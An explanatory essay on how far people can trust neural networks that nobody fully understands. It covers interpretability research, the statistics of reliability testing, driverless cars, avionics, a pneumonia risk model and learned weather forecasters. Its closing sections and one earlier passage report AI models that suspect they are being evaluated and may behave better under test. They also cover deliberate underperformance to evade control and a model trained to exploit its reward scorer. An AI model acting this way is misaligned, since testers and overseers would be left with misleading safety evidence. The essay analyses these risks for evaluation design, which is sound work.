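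Nobody needs this explanation to trust the network, because a computer can check all 12,769 answers. The study is useful mainly as evidence that training can produce a mechanism people can follow. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and its result does not apply to every network that learns the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a finding that networks without attention, the component that combines information from different positions in the input, can add without these identities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions are versions of one more abstract solution.

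### How much of a language model anyone can explain

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for part of the network. They built it from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features affected one another and the answer.

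When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph suggested that the model had first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. To test this, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. This supports London's warning that a plausible account of a decision may have little to do with how it was made.

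The team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The researchers chose those prompts, and even a successful graph captured only part of the calculation, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model they could explain. The method also took the model's attention as given, so it didn't explain why the model drew on some words more than others. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to understand.

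In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability research has produced little for the effort spent on it. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Forecasters don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns of activity, such as those linked to honesty, and work down to smaller parts only where that helps.

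The argument about compression is persuasive against a complete explanation that one person could hold in mind. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, since the researchers who changed Texas to California needed only a small part of the model. Large-scale patterns can also mislead, as the brain-like rhythms in the 6502 revealed almost nothing about how the chip worked.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has also moved away from trying to explain whole models. In March 2025 the team reported a test of how well *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into features, could help detect harmful requests. A much simpler tool called a *linear probe* did better, especially on kinds of request missing from its training examples. Like a single unit of a neural network, a probe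 computes one weighted sum of the model's internal signals.

In December 2025 the team proposed what it called a pragmatic vision for interpretability, in which researchers would start from a practical safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks where they can tell whether they have succeeded. Nanda had also argued that interpretability is unlikely to prove that a model is not deceiving people, because researchers cannot be sure they have found everything that matters inside it. Interpretability might still catch some deception that other safeguards miss, particularly if a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test.

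Nanda's approach makes interpretability more like ordinary testing. A probe can detect a harmful request even if nobody knows how the model recognises one, so the reason to trust the probe is its record on test cases. That may be enough for a filter backed by several other safeguards. It falls short of the equivalent of a medical scan that Amodei hoped for, which would have to find faults nobody had thought to look for.

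An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 came closer to such a scan. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the goal, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. This is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps, but some of the successful teams' clues came from the training data, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. The teams also knew that there was something to find.

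Other researchers still hope for complete explanations. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with nearly all of the weights fixed at zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. They traced how one of these models predicts whether a piece of text in a computer program ends with a single or a double quotation mark. The few parts they identified could do the task without the rest of the model, and the model failed without them. On average, the groups of parts that did simple tasks like this were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that performed equally well.

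Gao's team limited how the parts could affect each other, as chip designers do and Thompson chose not to. But the team estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. That makes them far too expensive for a commercial product, although the small models may reveal patterns that researchers can look for in larger ones.

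## How much testing is needed when a system is not understood

Researchers can explain only small parts of most large neural networks, so for now users have to rely mainly on tests. Whether tests are enough depends on how rare failures must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of the occasions when people use it. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

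(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*.

If 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure, the upper limit on the rate, by the rule of three, is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If two million patients then take the drug, up to 2,000 could have liver failure without contradicting the trial. The true number may well be zero, since the rule gives the highest rate that remains reasonably possible, not the most likely one. The rule also works only for harms that are very rare without the drug. People have heart attacks without taking any drug, so researchers need a comparison group, and usually many more patients, to detect an increase.

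The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that people will use it under the conditions in which it was tested. Driving down one quiet street 3,000 times is not 3,000 independent tests of driving. Strictly speaking, every repair to a program restarts the count, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. A drug trial in people under 65 doesn't establish an upper limit on the rate of harm among 80-year-olds.

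### Driverless cars and road deaths

In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. By the rule of three, the answer is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

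Even safe cars could fail this test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so they would have only a 5% chance of having none. Cars ten times as safe would still have about a 26% chance of at least one death. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer, although less serious crashes are common enough to measure:

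| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row gives the distance that cars that really were 20% better would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing it. For a 5% reduction in deaths, the distance is 215 billion miles. The human death rate, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, also changes while the cars are being tested. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show before release that driverless cars were safe enough.

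### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft have to meet a far stricter limit. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that one system meets the limit would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years.

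Software doesn't wear out, and a simple program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It fails when it happens to get an input that it handles wrongly. Programmers find such faults by testing, repair them and test again, so they might hope to predict the final failure rate from how the rate changes during testing.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated from the data of an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug, but on only 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for flight software. It would take hundreds of thousands of years for the last of these to cause a failure, because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first. Littlewood and Strigini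 cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone should believe who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing:

chance of running another *s* hours without failing = t / (t + s)

If we know nothing else about a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will keep running without failure is 50% for the next 1,000 hours, 10% for the next 9,000, and about one in a million for the next billion. Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different figures, but none comes close to justifying confidence in a billion hours. Anyone who has that confidence after 1,000 hours of testing must have been nearly as confident before the test began. Their confidence must come from knowing something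 about how the program works or how it was made.

### Combining evidence about parts

In older branches of engineering, much of the confidence in a structure comes from knowing how it behaves. If a beam holds twice its intended load, engineers can be fairly sure it will hold smaller loads too. But a program that handles the numbers 100 and 102 correctly may still fail at 101.

Engineers can also test the parts of a system separately and calculate how the whole will perform. Suppose three computers do the same calculation and the aircraft follows the majority. The system then fails only if at least two computers are wrong at once. If each is wrong once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the chance of failure on any run is about

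3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

because there are three possible pairs. Establishing this figure by testing the whole system would take about a trillion clean runs. By contrast, it takes only three million clean runs of each computer to show that it is wrong no more than once in a million. Knowing how the parts fit together has reduced the testing more than 100,000-fold.

This saving depends on the computers failing independently. Butler and Finelli think this assumption is reasonable for worn-out electronics if the computers have separate casings and power supplies. But three copies of one program contain the same bugs. If the program runs once a second, the chance that the system fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million when the computers fail independently, but about one in 280 when they always fail together.

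### Programs that fail together

One apparent solution is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more, checking its answers against a 28th program that had already been run on several million tests.

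The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0°, as well as when it is 180°.

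Littlewood and Strigini explain why programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other. Suppose the same 1% of inputs are difficult for every program. Each program gets a tenth of these wrong and everything else right, so it fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs then fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times as often as the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

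Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they studied only one problem, that most of the programmers had little work experience, and that the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing some of them of misdescribing it. The result means that engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that extra versions bring some improvement.

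Testers also cannot easily check whether very reliable programs fail independently of each other. Butler and Finelli point out that if two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no such failure.

The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Versions from a single language model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, but somebody would have to measure that.

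A mathematical proof can sometimes show what testing can't, because it covers every input. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. Computer checking has since greatly reduced the problem of errors. But a proof that an autopilot meets its specification doesn't show that it can handle ice on the wings if the specification leaves ice out. With neural networks it is often hard to write a specification at all, since nobody has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

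### What drug and aviation regulators require

The avionics standard that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical failure rate for software, because the available methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed". Instead, it gave guidance on good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance passengers needed. They describe a more cautious approach in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A developer can establish that figure with about 30,000 realistic tests. If a plant needs to be safer than that, its designers must add separate protection.

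Drug regulators accept a treatment whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms. US prescribing information must summarise what is known about a drug's mechanism or state that it is unknown, as Provigil's does. Trials before approval are usually too small to find rare harms, so companies must keep reporting serious side effects afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration can also order further studies.

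Aviation regulators want to know much more about how a system was made. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, proposed detailed specifications for AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence that its approach calls for:

- how developers chose and labelled the training data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use
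- how the network learned, and whether it performs well on new and slightly altered inputs
- explanations detailed enough for the people who use or oversee the system
- a workable role for those people, including a way to override the system
- monitoring for failures and worsening performance after the system enters service.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk. If people fully and independently check everything a tool produces, the tool may not need approval. According to Unmanned Airspace, the 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet generative AI or networks that learn by trial and error. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration also favoured starting with low-risk uses. It distinguished networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, whose earlier test results may no longer apply.

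None of this explains a network the way Nanda and colleagues explained their small one. A developer could document a network's data and training thoroughly without knowing what any particular weight does. Much of the evidence is about the process that produced the network, and Littlewood and Strigini show that such evidence establishes little on its own. If a method has produced a safe system in all *n* projects so far, someone with no other information should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

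The difference between drug and aviation rules can be defended. A serious side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 may be acceptable in a drug that saves many more, and doctors can detect it by monitoring a few hundred thousand patients. A failure on one flight in 10,000 would be intolerable, and the failure rate that passengers expect is too low to confirm by testing. Aircraft designers can also choose simple parts and keep them separate, whereas drug developers have to work with the body as it is.

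### Waymo's safety record

Driverless taxis now provide the kind of data that Kalra and Paddock thought no company could collect before release. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
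|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the most serious category, Waymo had about three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. All the figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, since about 32% of them go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%.

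The comparison group includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. The record therefore shows that the taxis crash less than typical traffic, but not necessarily less than a careful, sober driver. A study of insurance claims partly accounts for the old cars by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

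Waymo does the analysis itself, but it has published its methods in scientific journals, and outsiders can rerun the comparison with public data. A more important limit is that the comparison covers only surface streets in cities without much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on roads mapped in advance. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and only for a comparison with the national death rate.

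The figures also combine many versions of the software, although the rule of three assumes a system that doesn't change. A new version could be worse than the ones behind the record. Waymo replies that it evaluates each version before release and that the crash record helps show whether those evaluations work. This is reasonable, but the record is then partly evidence about Waymo's process, and that evidence may not apply to a version that differs greatly from earlier ones.

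### Staged release

Waymo could collect this record only by exposing the public to cars whose safety it had not yet fully established. *Staged release* limits that exposure by introducing a system to a few users or places and adding more only if the results are good. Drug development works this way, moving from small groups to large trials and then to general sale.

The rule of three gives a rough guide to how large each stage should be. Suppose there have been *n* uses without a failure, and the next stage contains *g* times as many. At the upper limit of 3/n, the expected number of failures is

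g × n × 3/n = 3g

A stage as large as all previous use combined therefore risks about three failures, and one ten times as large risks about 30. These numbers are the same whether there have been 1,000 uses so far or a million. Going straight from a trial of 3,000 people to two million patients makes g about 667, so the risk is about 2,000 failures, the number of possible liver failure cases in the earlier example.

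Testing in stages works only if failures show up before the next stage begins. A drug that causes cancer after ten years could pass every stage of a five-year plan. Each failure must also be small enough to survive and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not be true of an AI system able to escape human control. Finally, failures must not all happen at once. A faulty software update could reach every car in a fleet overnight, so it makes sense to release updates in stages as well.

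Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules, for instance by scheduling safety reviews as new data arrived. The reviews would give a regulator a set time to tighten the rules after bad results or relax them after good ones.

Very small stages also have a drawback, because people keep driving in the meantime. A study cited by Waymo, from the research organisation RAND, compared releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people with waiting until they are much safer, and found that releasing them earlier prevented more harm. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that public anger after a crash could shut down the whole industry, in which case an early release might save fewer lives than a later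 one.

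## Whether test results hold under new conditions

Waymo's safety record is poor evidence of how its taxis would handle an icy motorway. A change in conditions can also be harder to notice. A medical model can fail in the hospital that supplied its test cases, because doctors who follow its advice start treating their patients differently.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about a patient. The criminal-face network scored 0.954 on the same measure.

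Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so most patients with both had gone straight into hospital, often into intensive care. People with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble early and get help sooner. This care brought their death rate below that of other patients.

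A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home. An ordinary test would miss the error, as some invented figures show. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while about 11% of all patients die. If every asthma patient in the records had intensive care, the model learns the 5% figure and does well on further records from the same hospitals, where the rate is also 5%. Asthma patients' death rate rises to 20% only when the hospital acts on the prediction.

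The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, since the networks had trained on similar patients. They could have removed this pattern, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially prompt care, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy is protective. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

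Caruana and colleagues later studied 14,199 of these patients again, using an early form of the explainable boosting machine, which draws a chart for each feature. It scored 0.857, the best of the five methods they compared and roughly level with the old neural networks on the same patients. The charts showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The 1990s project had also used readable methods but had not noticed these two patterns, so being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that somebody will spot what is wrong with it.

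### London's reply

London denies that the asthma pattern was an error. The records could show how likely patients were to die given the care such patients usually get, and the model correctly rated asthma patients as low risk in that sense. A hospital could use it to find people who do badly despite ordinary care and may need more. London points out that the records could not show how likely any patient, with or without asthma, was to die if sent home, because every patient's outcome depended partly on treatment.

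Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts much of London's argument, saying that the original model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. But Caruana wants people to make that repair by reading the model and correcting it. London would instead limit each model to its validated uses, and fears that a readable model tempts people to treat its patterns as causes they can act on.

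London's account explains the error better, and someone could have applied it before training began by asking how the records were produced. But the hospital would have learned only that the model was unfit for deciding admissions, not which patients it would harm. The trial London asks for before a model enters use might not have identified those patients either. If few patients had asthma, better results for everyone else could have offset their extra deaths in the overall results.

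London also thinks that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would have learned how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients without intensive care. Those records would have to include asthma patients who went without intensive care, and Caruana (2017) notes that deliberately collecting such data would be unethical.

Caruana's repair is also incomplete. An expert can change the weight for asthma from negative to positive, but can't get the correct value from the records. Experts also tend to correct only the patterns that surprise them. They expect cancer to raise the risk of dying from pneumonia, so nobody would question a chart that shows this, even though the size of the increase depends on treatment just as much as the asthma weight does.

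### Physics and past data as rival forecasters

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner comparison between a system built on known mechanisms and one that has learned only from past results. Forecasters run both kinds side by side and can see within days which was closer to the actual weather.

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches next week. A learned model is a neural network that trains on several decades of past weather without being given the equations. It typically learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now.

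The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a leading physics-based model, the IFS, and in February 2025 it put a learned model, AIFS, into regular service as well. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in minutes and is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as a conventional system. It is also more accurate on most measures. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS is 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS in the medium range, which means its six-day forecast is about as good as the IFS's forecast for five or five and a half days. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version that also predicts ocean waves cut the error in wave height by about 10% when checked against buoys and satellites.

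These results are averages, and most weather is ordinary, so they mainly reflect how well the forecasts do in ordinary weather. People need forecasts most when the weather is unlike anything they have prepared for, and such weather may also be unlike anything in the training data.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned weather model could predict storms stronger than those in its training data. They trained the model, FourCastNet, on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. The first was complete, and the second left out every moment when a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere. The third left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The last two left out strong storms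 in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The team trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The lower the air pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm. The versions trained without strong storms had no tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals in their training data, and the test storms all fell below 970. Versions trained on strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The others' predictions barely went below 980. When the team started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these versions predicted that it would weaken.

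Average scores did not reveal this, because all the versions did about equally well on global weather and on weaker storms. A few days before a devastating hurricane, a forecaster relying on the deprived version would have seen a confident forecast of a moderate one.

The versions whose training data left out strong storms in only one ocean did much better. They predicted that the unseen storms would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms they did about as well as the version trained on everything. The network had apparently learned something from strong storms in one ocean that also applied in another. The training data for all the versions included plenty of deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these did not help in the same way. Those storms get their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical ones run on heat released by condensing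 water. To help, the low pressures in the training data had to come from storms that work in the same way as the unseen ones.

FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues studied only one kind of extreme weather. But other evidence also suggests that learned models are weaker on rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted the paths of tropical storms better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly.

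### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined a much larger set of events. For each square of a global grid and each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. Over land in 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting each grid square and time separately. The three learned models mostly beat the European Centre's physics-based forecast across all weather, but the physics-based forecast beat all three on the record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The learned models' errors also grew steadily with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a built-in difficulty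 with extrapolation.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. Their main objection is that the models in question give a single forecast and learn by minimising the squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C. A forecast of *f* degrees then has an average squared error of

½(30 − f)² + ½(40 − f)²

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, and a network is trained to minimise its expected squared error. For a forecast of *f*, that error is 50 if *f* is 30 or 40, but only 25 if *f* is 35. The network should therefore forecast 35°C, even though that temperature will not occur. If the old record is 38°C, the network will miss every new record while making the best possible forecasts by the standard it trained on. A single run of a physics-based model would show 40°C about half the time. Scoring only the days that turned out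 hot makes that run look better, even if it contains no more information about tomorrow than the network's forecast.

A fairer test compares *ensembles*, which are sets of about 50 forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, did this for heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

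(forecast probability of a record − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 when the record falls and 0.09 when it stands, so lower is better.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
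| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

Brussels broke its 1979–2017 temperature record on 19 July 2022. The physics-based ensemble predicted too low a temperature at every lead time shown, from four and a half days to 12 hours ahead. The learned models' early predictions were too high, but their later ones corrected the error.

The ranking depends partly on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's estimates, which the learned models had also trained on. The learned models lost most of their lead when tested against a different reconstruction of past weather. They were ahead again, by 7 to 19% on the Brier score for records, when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The station results are the most convincing, because neither learned model had trained directly on those measurements.

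### How far the new results go

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on weather well past the old records. In two-day forecasts of heat, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55 to 62% better at a threshold two standard deviations higher. The standard deviation here measures how much a month's highest temperature varies from year to year.

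This is only weak evidence against the idea that learned models fail at extremes, because there were just 28 cases of heat that far beyond the record, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ones. This doesn't show that WeatherNext 2 is worse, because judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme favours a model that predicts extremes too often. There is therefore hardly any direct evidence about how well the models forecast the most extreme heat. For wind, the learned models' advantage often shrank or disappeared further beyond the record.

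Weather that breaks a local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. A temperature that breaks the record in Brussels, for example, may be ordinary in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that the learned model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. This fits the finding that FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about storms in one ocean to storms in another.

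*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the location of about 90% of 41 tropical storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But the model still underestimated the strongest winds, and the ensemble's forecasts were closer to their actual strength.

So the claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond past records is too strong, at least for heat. The narrower claim that they struggle with events unlike anything in their training data has not been refuted, because most of the new tests don't address it. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing learned ensembles too.

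### The fitted parts of physics-based models

The comparison is also less clean than a contest between physics and past data. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than the boxes of a physics-based model, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas and adjust some of the numbers in these to match observations. Many weather services then correct the output statistically. Wessel and colleagues used a correction of this form, fitted separately for each place and range on forecasts from 2018 and 2019:

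corrected temperature = a + b × (average of the ensemble) + seasonal adjustment

A similar formula corrects the spread of the forecasts. Neither formula contains any physics, but together they cut the share of heat records that the whole ensemble missed from about 40% to about the learned models' level. However, the corrected forecasts predicted roughly 1.4 times as many records as occurred.

Learned weather models depend on physics-based models. They train on a reconstruction of past weather made by combining observations with a physics-based model, and most still start each forecast from conditions that a physics-based system has calculated.

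Being built on known equations did not make the physics-based model better at forecasting record heat, though it may explain why the model was better at forecasting the strongest winds. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel, which seems wise even if learned ensembles are better on average. When the two disagree about a coming storm, forecasters know to be careful. A second learned model would be a weaker check. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tend to go wrong on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they share training data, much as separately written programs can share bugs.

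### Systems that respond to being tested

A storm behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking the forecast, and so does a bridge or a drug whether or not anyone is testing it. Patients in a drug trial may feel better because they know they are in one, which is why researchers use dummy pills, but the drug's molecules act the same way as in ordinary use.

Some systems behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned pollution controls fully on only during them. Engineers put that software there deliberately, but training could produce a similar difference in an AI model without anybody intending it.

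Recent AI models often consider that they may be under evaluation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic says that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, November 2026).

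Invented figures again show why. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of tests, the testers will see a failure rate of

4% × 5% = 0.2%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, the rate there will be

90% × 5% = 4.5%

which is more than 20 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

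The 96% figure does not show that this is happening. A model may consider that it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. If models suspect a test as often in real use, the tests may still be representative. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report that the Institute published in December 2025, states that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but that there was not yet evidence of their doing so unprompted. This is mildly reassuring, but models have changed a great deal since that report, and such evidence is hard to get if the behaviour depends on not being watched.

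### Better tests or inside knowledge

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. Researchers found that something was wrong with Volkswagen's cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, without reading the software. Testers of AI models can similarly build tests from real tasks, although models may notice smaller differences between tests and real use as they improve. Testers can also look separately at the cases in which the model showed no suspicion, but this leaves them with much less evidence. If a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of 1,000 cases, only 40 remain. If none of the 40 goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% if none of the full 1,000 does. Those 40 may also be unusual, for example because they were too simple to arouse suspicion.

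Knowledge of the model's inner workings could help where tests cannot be made realistic enough. Researchers could look for activity linked to the suspicion of being tested, reduce it, and see whether the model behaves worse, much as Anthropic's researchers replaced the activity that represented Texas in their model. This would test whether the suspicion affects what the model does. But a reassuring result would be convincing only if the researchers had found all the relevant activity, and Nanda doubts that they can be sure of this. Altering a model's activity may also put it into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so the experiment would itself be a test under unusual conditions.

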